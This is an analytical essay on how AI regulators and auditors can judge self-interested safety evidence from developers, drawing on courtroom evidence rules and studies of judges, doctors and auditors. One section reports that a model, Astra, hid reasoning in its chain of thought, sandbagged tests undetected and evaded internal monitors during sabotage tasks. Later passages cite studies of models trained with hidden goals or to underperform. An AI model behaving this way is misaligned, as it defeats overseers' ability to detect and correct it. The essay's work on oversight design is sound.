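Part of the decision concerned when a judge may take a case away from the jury at one party's request. The judge must look at all the evidence but disregard anything in that party's favour that jurors would be free to disbelieve. The judge can rely on that party's evidence if nobody has contradicted or discredited it, "at least to the extent that that evidence comes from disinterested witnesses". The Court noted that the same standard applies to summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial.

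The rule protects the jury's right to decide whom to believe. An AI regulator has no jury, so it can't simply copy the rule. But the rule also stops interested parties from avoiding a full examination by relying only on their own word, and regulators need to prevent that too. For example, a developer may ask for a quick review by claiming that its new model is only a small update. METR doubted such a claim about Claude Opus 4.6. An adapted rule would require evidence from a disinterested source that the change was small before allowing a quick review. The developer's own evidence would still count in a full review.

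Applied strictly, this would put almost every model through a full review, because so little disinterested evidence exists. Texas courts are more flexible. Under the procedural rule that the Texas Fourteenth Court of Appeals applied, a judge can decide a case on an interested witness's uncontradicted evidence if it is clear, credible and consistent and the other side could readily have countered it. An AI regulator might likewise grant a quick review based on a developer's own evidence once someone with access has tried and failed to disprove it.

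### Missing evidence

In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones, and the boy got back only the empty setting. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume its stones had been of the finest quality. The case is a classic example of an adverse inference, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it.

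The inference depends on that party having the evidence and a reason to show it if it helps. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Reeves* that once jurors reject an employer's explanation for firing someone, discrimination may be the most likely explanation left, because the employer is in the best position to give the real reason. AI developers are in the same position with their own tests, so the reasoning carries over to them, as the disclosure game would suggest.

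Courts limit the inference because evidence can also be lost innocently. Since 2015, federal judges have had to find that a party meant to deprive its opponent of electronic records before telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable. This protects litigants from losing a case through carelessness. A regulator can also require intent before inferring that missing records were unfavourable, but it should not treat claims that depended on carelessly lost records as verified. If a developer deletes all its logs after 30 days, the deletion is not evidence of what they contained, but any claim that depended on them remains unchecked.

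The reason for a gap in the evidence also matters. OpenAI was sensible to shut down the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a regulator that assumed the worst about the missing evidence would be punishing the company for that decision. But some of the investigators' questions about the model went unanswered.

A regulator with the legal power to demand evidence should also ask for it before inferring anything from its absence, since asking is easier than guessing what it contains. Jurors infer because they can't demand documents.

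### One proven falsehood

Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately lied about something important may disbelieve everything else the witness said, or accept the parts they think are true. California courts have a similar rule. In a 1978 decision excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the court noted that a fact-finder need not believe even uncontradicted testimony, especially if it is self-serving and the witness's other testimony seems untruthful.

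A lie shows that a witness is willing to lie, but it doesn't show what else the witness would lie about. In *Reeves*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that dishonesty about an important fact can be evidence of guilt. It then cited an earlier ruling that this inference is weak if the lie was meant to hide something else. Similarly, misleading a competitor about a launch date doesn't show that an AI company would rig a safety test.

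Rejecting everything from a dishonest source can also discard a lot of accurate evidence. Suppose one developer in ten is dishonest and reports a fifth of its failed tests as passes, while the others never do. In the running example, where the test has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, a pass reported by an unknown developer leaves a 3.0% chance that the model is unsafe. If an investigator proves that this developer once faked a different result, the chance rises to 6.8%. Ignoring the pass would return it to 20%, so the pass is still useful evidence here despite the earlier lie. The true figure could be higher than 6.8%, since a dishonest company may lie most when the stakes are highest.

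After a proven falsehood, a regulator could check more by requiring outsiders to inspect or repeat every test the developer relies on, for a fixed period. Unlike a witness, a company may also consist of thousands of people, so if one manager altered a result, the regulator should want to know which other results that manager handled and who else knew.

The words "deliberately" and "important" in the jury instruction are worth keeping. If a regulator treated corrections like Anthropic's revised answer to METR about training as lies, developers would soon send it fewer corrections. After learning that one of Anthropic's experiments was flawed, METR expected somewhat more undetected errors in the others, and a regulator could still do the same.

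### OpenAI's admissions about Astra

American courts usually keep out second-hand accounts of what someone said outside court. One exception allows a statement by an absent person if it was so damaging to them that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who told an investigator that it belonged to a man named Williamson. Harris had incriminated himself but also shifted blame onto Williamson. The Court held that the exception covered only the parts of his account that themselves incriminated him, because mixing falsehood with damaging truth is an effective way to lie.

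In September 2026 OpenAI made two statements about Astra that look like admissions. On 1 September it announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed any model there. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

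The Critical rating had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Not all of the delay resulted from the admission, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's extra caution to the Hugging Face attack as well as to early evidence about Astra.

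The announcement was also good publicity. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks and had broken out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer. The TechRadar headline *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented the warning as a statement of the model's skill. A security company that wants to find flaws before criminals do could read the Critical rating as a reason to buy.

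An admission is strong evidence only when the developer would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model has reached the Critical level. If admitting this would only damage the developer, suppose it would do so 60% of the time when the admission is true and 2% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 30, and the admission raises the chance to 88%. If the admission also attracts customers, the developer might make it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. The ratio falls to 4, and the admission raises the chance to only 50%.

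These invented figures would matter little in deciding whether to demand safeguards, because a 50% chance of such a dangerous ability is reason enough. They matter more if the regulator takes the admission as a sign of candour and checks the company's other claims less carefully. OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating also included attacks that outsiders could reproduce, so a regulator would not have to judge the company's motives.

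OpenAI gained less from admitting that Astra was harder to monitor, since few customers would pay extra for that. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they feared other companies would copy and extend Astra's design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

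It is less clear that OpenAI volunteered the information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company published its 1 September post on the same day as a report by the news site The Information. In the post, OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" but did not mention that such monitoring had become less effective. It disclosed this in the system card when Astra came out. OpenAI may always have planned to do so, but by then journalists were already writing about the model, and silence would have looked worse. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gave the company another reason to be accurate. Such pressures make an admission more reliable but weaker evidence of candour.

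Alongside the decline in monitoring, OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Following *Williamson*, an assessor can accept the decline without giving these reassurances any extra weight. The decline may even weaken them. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, it would get 80 flags. If Astra also misbehaved 100 times but the monitors caught only 40, it would get half as many flags without behaving any better. As with Anthropic's monitoring figures, an assessor can't rule this out without knowing how often the monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

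The Illinois appeal court was therefore right in 1880 to refuse to give testimony against interest automatic extra weight, at least for AI companies. Regulators should still consider whether a statement goes against the developer's interest, but they should also ask what the developer stood to lose by speaking, what it would have lost by staying silent, and which related claims the admission makes more persuasive than they should be.

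### Demeanour

Jurors may also judge a witness's manner, on the assumption that it reveals lying. A Minnesota instruction, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Duluth's *CIVJIG 12.15 Evaluation of Testimony* (2001), suggests they ask whether the witness seemed sincere, frank and direct.

Seeming honest is weak evidence that a speaker is telling the truth. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so speakers were about 1.15 times as likely to seem honest when telling the truth as when lying. If there is a 20% chance that a speaker is lying, seeming honest reduces it to about 18%.

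Judging credibility by manner also leaves room for prejudice. The Ninth Circuit's *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses*, the version for criminal trials, warns jurors against bias based on characteristics such as race, gender or economic circumstances. In a safety review, an executive who speaks fluent English might make a better impression than a nervous engineer who knows more.

Regulators should ignore demeanour altogether, because most developer evidence is written and a frank tone in a system card may reflect good editing. They should still question developers live, as courts do with witnesses. METR's requests for details, rather than anyone's demeanour, led Anthropic to correct its answer about training.

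### Research done for the occasion

A federal appeals court had to decide whether jurors could hear experts who claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects. None had studied the question before being hired for such lawsuits. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. (on Remand)*, Judge Kozinski (1995) gave great weight to whether an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the litigation.

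He gave three reasons. An expert who reached a conclusion before anyone offered to pay for it is less likely to be biased, and the earlier record limits how far the expert can adjust it to suit a client. Independent research normally has to meet other people's standards to attract funding. And few scientists will already be studying the exact question in a case, so lawyers can't easily pick one who agrees with them.

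A regulator that applied this preference literally would reject or discount most AI safety evidence, because developers run many of their tests to justify a release. But a test run for a release decision is not necessarily designed to produce a particular answer, and outsiders often find it hard to tell whether one was.

Kozinski's point about the earlier record does carry over. Developers produce a lot of evidence for their own engineers, who need to know what a model can do to improve it, and the company wastes its own money if that evidence is wrong. Results produced before the company knew which answer it would need are therefore more credible than results from a test it designed a week before launch. An assessor could ask for those earlier results and compare them with the system card.

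Research produced for a legal or regulatory decision is not always suspect. *A House with No Foundation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts research for lawsuits with research for drug approval. Drug companies follow protocols set by the regulator, and technically competent, sceptical officials review the results. Research for a lawsuit is often meant to reach a particular result, and the judges and jurors who assess it usually lack scientific training. AI safety tests today share features of both. There would be less reason to distrust them if regulators set the protocols and employed people who could understand the results.

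Without independent research, Kozinski would accept peer-reviewed work, or else a precise account of the method and an objective source showing that other scientists use it. The Bendectin experts had offered only their qualifications, their conclusions and "their assurances of reliability". An assessor could apply this standard to a system card almost unchanged. In a footnote, Kozinski also asked what to infer when only a party's own experts have tested a method, and left the question open. The same question applies directly to benchmarks that a developer builds for itself. An outsider should at least test whether such a benchmark detects the danger it is meant to detect.

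The court excluded the evidence, which fits a trial because the jury hears evidence only once. A regulator can ask for the missing explanation and give the test little weight until the explanation arrives. That would also be fairer than rejecting research because of who paid for it, as the Supreme Court did in the Exxon footnote.

### A version for safety reviewers

The committee behind the Ninth Circuit instruction recommends giving it to jurors at the start of a trial, so that they know what to look for. A regulator could publish its own version before developers submit anything.

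| Courtroom rule | Verdict | What the assessor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Keep | Commission a second source that shares neither the developer's interest nor its methods |
| Doubt about interested claims that nobody could readily contradict | Keep, with a stricter test | Count a lack of contradiction only if someone with access tried to disprove the claim |
| No judgment without a trial on an interested party's word | Change | Refuse a quick review unless the evidence is disinterested or has survived such an attempt |
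| Adverse inference | Change | Demand the evidence first, and presume the worst only after an unjustified refusal or deliberate destruction |
| Disbelief after one falsehood | Change | Check more of the developer's evidence instead of rejecting it all |
| Statements against interest | Change | Separate the admission from the reassurances around it |
| Demeanour | Drop | Ask follow-up questions and ignore how people come across |
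| Preference for research independent of litigation | Change | Prefer results from before the developer knew which answer it needed, and otherwise require a precise method |

Auditors who work by invitation would have to adapt the fourth row, because they can't demand evidence. They have to infer more from a refusal than a regulator would, and they should report what they asked for, what the developer refused and the reason it gave. A regulator that reads the audit can then use its own powers to get the missing evidence.

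## Whether experts judge interested evidence better than jurors

Many courtroom rules on credibility exist because lawyers doubt that jurors can weigh evidence well on their own. Whether a regulator staffed by scientists and auditors needs fewer of these rules depends partly on how much expertise improves three skills: spotting flaws in a study, adjusting for the interest of whoever supplied it, and ignoring information that should not count. Experiments on doctors, judges and auditors suggest that expertise helps a lot with spotting flaws and much less reliably with the other two.

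### Spotting a weak study

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, depending on features such as blinding, sample size and dropout rates. Each summary either said that a drug company funded the trial, said that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public agency, funded it, or didn't mention funding. The researchers assigned rigour and funding at random so they could separate their effects.

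| Change in the summary | Effect on the odds that a doctor was more willing to prescribe the drug |
|---|---|
| High rigour instead of medium | Multiplied by 3.07 |
| Low rigour instead of medium | Multiplied by 0.64 |
| Company funding instead of no funding statement | Multiplied by 0.68 |
| Company funding instead of NIH funding | Multiplied by 0.52 |

The doctors recognised good methods and acted on them. Going from low to high rigour raised the odds almost fivefold.

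Jurors seem to find it harder to judge scientific evidence. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a trial summary in which an expert described his own study, which was either sound or seriously flawed. Participants rated the study lower when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confounding factor or when the experimenter could have influenced the results. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, describes an experiment in which a forensic scientist's experience appeared to sway jurors more than scientific validation of the method did.

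Judges did little better at the same task. In 2000, Kovera and McAuliff asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a study, and similar flaws in it made no reliable difference to their decisions. The doctors succeeded because they knew about clinical trials, which judges are not trained in. An AI regulator therefore needs people who have designed and run tests of AI models. A distinguished lawyer or accountant without that background might miss the same flaws a juror would.

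### Adjusting for who paid

Company funding made the internists less willing to prescribe by about as much as a drop from medium to low rigour. The effect was similar at every level of rigour, so they were in effect applying a fixed discount. They still took quality into account. If the odds ratios multiply, their odds of being willing to prescribe were about twice as high for a drug with a high-rigour company-funded trial as for one with a medium-rigour trial and no funding statement.

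The doctors also rated identical methods as less rigorous when a company had paid. They may have been double counting, as critics of a uniform discount fear, or sensibly guessing at details that a short summary leaves out. Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned by the discount and thought rigour should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard. But the trials were fictional, so nobody can calculate the right discount for them.

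Two later experiments found no clear discount for industry funding. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions and removed the drugs' names. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) used one invented trial of an antipsychotic and varied its funding and result.

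| | Kesselheim and colleagues | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | Tijdink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 269 American internists | 354 French general practitioners | 393 Dutch psychiatrists |
| Did they know the study was about funding? | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of disclosing company funding | Odds of greater confidence fell by 29% | Confidence rose by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval: −0.6 to 1.0) | Credibility fell by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% interval: 0.47 lower to 0.28 higher) |

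NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that the internists knew the trials were invented and the researchers were interested in funding disclosure, which may have led them to discount more than they would in practice. The French study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest one. When the researchers' financial ties were disclosed as well as the funding, confidence fell by 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.4. The Dutch estimate is more precise and makes a fall of more than half a point unlikely.

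Readers may also have assumed that a company had paid for any trial of a new drug, in which case they learned nothing from the disclosure. Similarly, AI assessors already know that a system card comes from the developer.

On average, the Dutch psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence results at 8.0 out of 10, and their agreement that its funding harms the validity of those results at 6.9. Yet those who agreed most strongly judged the company-funded trial no more harshly than the others did. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* likewise reports that most physicians say they would discount findings from a source with a conflict. An assessor's sincere promise to allow for a developer's interest is therefore weak evidence that the assessor will do so.

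The psychiatrists were instead suspicious of favourable results. They rated the trial's credibility 5.10 when the new drug did no better than an existing one, and 4.29 when it did better. This makes sense if they expected unfavourable trials to stay unpublished. But a company has more reason to exaggerate a success than a failure, so an ideal reader would have been most suspicious of a favourable result that a company had paid for. The psychiatrists showed no sign of combining the result and the funding source in this way.

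The psychiatrists' ties to industry may have mattered too. Those who had recently seen a drug company's representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible than the others, while those with research experience rated it 0.6 points less credible. The researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, so the visits may not have caused the higher ratings.

Jurors can adjust for a source's interest if they know about it. In 2000 Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus reported that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was hard to follow. People who can't judge the content apparently rely more on what they know about the speaker.

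In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested a more useful cue: whether an expert was blinded, meaning that an intermediary chose and paid him and he didn't know which side had asked for his opinion. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts, one of whom was blinded in some versions. When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert doubled or halved the odds of that finding, depending on which side he supported, which would move 46% to about 63% or 30%. He also changed the average damages by more than $100,000.

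Later experiments in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* had more mixed results. Juries deliberating on a civil case found blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, a blinded defence expert made acquittal more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect.

Blinding also does not prevent selective reporting if a litigant can secretly order five blinded opinions and show the jury only the most favorable one. An AI regulator that relied on blinded opinions would need to know how many the developer had ordered. The regulator might also have specialists grade a model's answers without telling them whose model it was or which grade would block its release.

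### Ignoring what they have read

A regulator that excludes a developer's result, or gives it half weight, is asking its staff to ignore or discount something they have read. Judges regularly have to do the same. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 judges at five training conferences. They gave some judges a short case and others the same case plus information that the law required them to disregard.

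| Information to disregard | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| The injured man had demanded $175,000 to settle | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The injured man had demanded $10 million to settle | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff had privately told his lawyer that he never asked for what he was now claiming | 55.6% ruled for him | 29.2% |
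| Witnesses described the sexual history of a woman alleging assault | 49.1% convicted the defendant | 20.0% |
| The injured man had old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |

In the last three cases, the right-hand column covers only judges who had ruled the information inadmissible. Chance could plausibly explain the difference over the fraud convictions. The settlement demands shifted awards across the whole range. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one.

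These figures might partly reflect which judges chose to exclude the information, but the gap remains when the judges who admitted it are included. Of all 48 judges who saw the sexual history, 8 convicted, or about 17%.

The judges did succeed in two other cases. They disregarded a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer, and they did not let the result of a search affect their view of whether the police had grounds for it.

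Jurors also have trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence. Nancy Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies in 2006 and found that such evidence affected verdicts even after a judge told jurors to ignore it. According to *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), the effect was small but robust. When the evidence helped the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it or said the evidence had been obtained illegally. The judges did well in a similar situation, perhaps because they respect the rules on police conduct more than jurors do. The experiments used different cases, though, so the contrast is only suggestive. Wistrich and colleagues found one earlier experiment on judges, by Landsman and Rakos, in which inadmissible evidence influenced judges about as much as it influenced members of the public.

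The settlement demands worked through anchoring, in which a number pulls people's estimates towards it even when they know they should not use it. Developers' reports contain many potential anchors, such as a claim that the risk is "very low". An assessor who reads this claim first may still end up close to the developer's view, even after trying to be sceptical. As a simple precaution, assessors can examine the data and write down their own estimate before they read the developer's conclusion. A regulator that wants to apply a numerical discount should also calculate it on paper, because nobody can be sure of halving a claim's influence on their judgement just by trying to.

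Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judge who oversees settlement talks should not decide the case. A regulator could similarly bar the officials who negotiate access with a developer from deciding whether to approve a release. The research that Wistrich and colleagues review also suggests that people disregard information more easily once they have reason to doubt it. Telling an assessor that a test missed half of a set of deliberately unsafe models will probably work better than telling the assessor to ignore the test because the developer ran it.

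### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Financial auditors have long argued about how suspicious to be before they have seen any evidence. American auditing standards long took the neutral position, in which the auditor assumes neither dishonesty nor unquestioned honesty on management's part. The alternative is presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise.

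In a 2009 review of the research, the accounting professor Mark Nelson favoured a definition of scepticism closer to presumptive doubt. He called auditors sceptical if their judgments and decisions reflected a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim was wrong, given the available evidence. He accepted that auditors could be too sceptical and make audits needlessly expensive.

Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, tested whether neutral scepticism or doubt better describes what sceptical auditors do. They recruited 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at one of the four largest accounting firms in the Netherlands. Each auditor completed one personality questionnaire measuring neutral scepticism, such as a questioning mind, and another measuring trust in people, which the researchers reverse-scored to measure doubt. The auditors then assessed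 a client with either a stronger or a weaker control environment (the company's safeguards against error and fraud).

The measure of doubt better predicted sceptical judgments, such as disbelieving management's explanation or suspecting fraud, particularly when the risk was higher. Quadackers and colleagues concluded that this supports presumptive doubt, because auditing standards call for more scepticism when risk is high. But the experiment measured how sceptical the auditors were, and a distrustful auditor would score highly even if management were telling the truth. To show that doubt improves accuracy, researchers would also need to include cases in which management is honest, and count both false accusations and missed frauds.

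Nelson's distinction between sceptical judgments and sceptical actions settles part of the argument. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer has hidden a failed test. Inspecting the logs would cost $1 million and would certainly expose any deception, which would otherwise cause $100 million of harm. The inspection prevents $2 million of expected harm, so the assessor should do it even while thinking the developer is almost certainly honest. With these figures, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of deception is above 1%. An assessor can therefore keep neutral beliefs and still check as thoroughly as a suspicious one.

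Starting beliefs matter more for claims that nobody can check. Presumptive doubt then means giving the claim less weight, and the assessor has to decide how much less with little guidance from the auditing experiments.

### What experience does to scepticism

Experience could make auditors more sceptical by teaching them what fraud looks like, but it could also make them less sceptical. Nelson pointed out that auditors rarely encounter fraud and so learn that most anomalies have innocent explanations. If one anomaly in 100 conceals a fraud, an auditor who has examined 50 anomalies has about a 60% chance of never having encountered a fraud.

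The evidence conflicts, partly because scepticism may not rise or fall steadily with experience. A review of research from 2013 to 2015 on the website of IFAC, the global accountancy federation, describes a study by Sargent that compared auditors at different career stages. More experienced auditors were generally more sceptical of clients' explanations. But auditors with low or average scores for sceptical traits started out very sceptical, became less so in mid-career, and returned to their original level as experienced managers. Those with high scores started out less sceptical and became more so throughout their careers. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the effect of experience depending on which career stages they compare.

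More sceptical auditors may still miss warning signs. In an experiment by Brazel and colleagues, summarised by IFAC, auditors were generally insensitive to a warning sign of fraud. A prompt pointing to it helped only when they had already rated the client's fraud risk as high. An AI assessor who initially considers a developer low-risk might similarly miss a warning sign, even with a checklist.

Auditors' judgement also depends on their firm. Carpenter and Reimers found that audit managers identified fraud risks more effectively when the partner in charge emphasised scepticism. In a survey by Cohen and colleagues, auditors inclined to presumptive doubt felt less suited to their jobs, trusted their organisations less and were more likely to intend to leave. If they leave, an audit firm could become less suspicious over time without anyone changing their mind. Regulators could have the same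 problem if they treat sceptical staff as obstructive.

### What a standing assessor can do

Jurors decide only one case, while a regulator or audit firm can rerun doubtful tests, compare many developers, and find out later whether its past decisions were right. These advantages come from its position as much as from its staff's skill.

Comparing reports can reveal a bias that is hard to see in any one of them. If a developer resolves six of ten judgment calls in its own favour in one system card, that is weak evidence of bias. But if an assessor pools ten such cards from the same company and finds at least 60 favourable calls out of 100, a neutral developer would produce that result only about 3% of the time. The assessor needs consistent records and has to decide which calls could reasonably have gone either way before seeing how the developer resolved them.

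An assessor can also publish its reasons, while a jury normally gives only a verdict. But having to give reasons does not always improve a judgment. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it helps most when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. An official who knows that the minister wants a model approved may just write a better argument for approving it. Reviewers from outside the agency, whose views the official can't predict, would be a better audience.

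### Whether AI assessors get useful feedback

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it can be trusted only when the situation contains regular cues and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Long experience alone is therefore not enough. Firefighters can develop good intuition because they see how fires behave. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but prices may contain too few regular cues to learn from.

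AI assessors get reasonably quick feedback on claims about what a model can do. If a developer publishes a benchmark score, an outsider can often test the released model within weeks, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3. Assessors get much less feedback on claims about rare disasters. Suppose an assessor is unsure whether a model has a 1% or a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. A year without one is 99% likely in the first case and 95% likely in the second, so it favors the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04.

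Learning from past decisions is slow for the same reason. In the earlier example, 2.6% of the models that a perfectly accurate assessor approved were unsafe, compared with 6.3% for an assessor that careless developers had partly persuaded. Suppose each approves ten models a year and half of the unsafe ones cause visible harm. Over a decade, the accurate assessor would see an average of about 1.3 failures and the persuadable one about 3.2. But the accurate assessor has a 14% chance of seeing three or more, and the persuadable one has a 39% chance of seeing two or fewer. An assessor that blocks a model may also never find out whether the model was safe.

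Researchers can provide faster feedback by building cases with known answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Later that year, in a similar exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team built models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team could not reliably tell them from honest ones. These exercises measure how well people investigate a model, which is only part of judging a company's report about it.

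The experiments on doctors, judges and auditors offer only indirect guidance for the rest of an AI assessor's job. AI assessors usually have longer reports, more time and a chance to question the developer, and their field has less agreement about what counts as a sound test.

AI researchers have begun to borrow safeguards from other fields. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommended more auditing and security testing of AI companies, although several of them worked for a firm that sells such services. RAND, the research institute that oversaw the review, gave the peer reviewers a full statement of these interests and asked them whether the method favoured the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that such disclosure makes reviewers scrutinise papers more closely.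 But in a 2019 trial covering about 3,000 reviews at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues randomly disclosed authors' conflicts to reviewers and found that their ratings barely changed. RAND's specific questions may work better than disclosure alone, because reviewers then know what to look for.

A regulator could test how well its own staff judge interested evidence. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. A regulator could similarly plant a known flaw, such as a missing test run, in some system cards, mix these with real ones, and reveal who paid for the work to only half of the assessors. If assessors caught 40 of 50 planted flaws, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The regulator would need about 300 flaws, with the same share caught, to show that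 the rate was above 75%.

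## When the auditor depends on the developer

An outside auditor is supposed to provide the disinterested evidence that a developer can't. But the developer often chooses the auditor, pays for the work, decides what the auditor may see and for how long, and controls part of what gets published. This gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, so its report may not be disinterested either.

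An auditor's dependence on the developer can matter even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer privately hires three auditors, who each independently run the sound test from the running example, and publishes only the most favourable report. The chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe rises from 2.6% to 6.3%, the same as if the developer had run the test up to three times itself and hidden the failures.

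### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment on 473 plants, about half of which kept this arrangement.

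For the other half, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, so an auditor no longer risked losing a customer by reporting a violation. Independent engineers also back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The researchers also had engineers measure the true pollution levels at plants in both groups. Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. So at least 52 of every 93 reports of compliance were false. Auditors were at most about 1.13 times as likely to report compliance when a plant complied as when it didn't, so the regulator learned almost nothing from such a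 report.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. If false reports about particles fell by that much, the likelihood ratio would rise to about 5.7. Some auditors worked under both arrangements and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. The plants also reduced their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

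The experiment is strong evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks auditors can make their reports more accurate. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Engineers could settle a dispute by measuring a chimney's emissions again, while AI assessors have no agreed way to measure how safe a model is. An AI regulator could still back-check the repeatable parts of an audit, such as test scores and log searches.

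### Experts who knew which side had hired them

An expert's judgement can shift towards a client even without an obvious threat of losing business. In another 2013 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous several sex offenders were. The researchers trained them all to use two standard scoring tools and gave them the same four case files, but told some that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence.

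Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. On a psychopathy checklist that requires a lot of judgement, the gap was about 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations in three of the four cases. At the top of that range, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side they worked for had no effect. The gap was smaller on the other tool, which relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions.

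The researchers assigned experts to sides at random, so the gap did not come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts. In real cases lawyers can pick them, which could make the gap larger. AI developers that choose their own auditors can do the same.

An auditor's loyalty to the developer can do little to affect a check of whether the company ran every test it listed. It can more easily affect a judgment about whether a safety case is convincing, so regulators should worry most about the auditor's independence when reading that part of the report.

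### Payment and access at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so they can observe a model during development and question the people building it.

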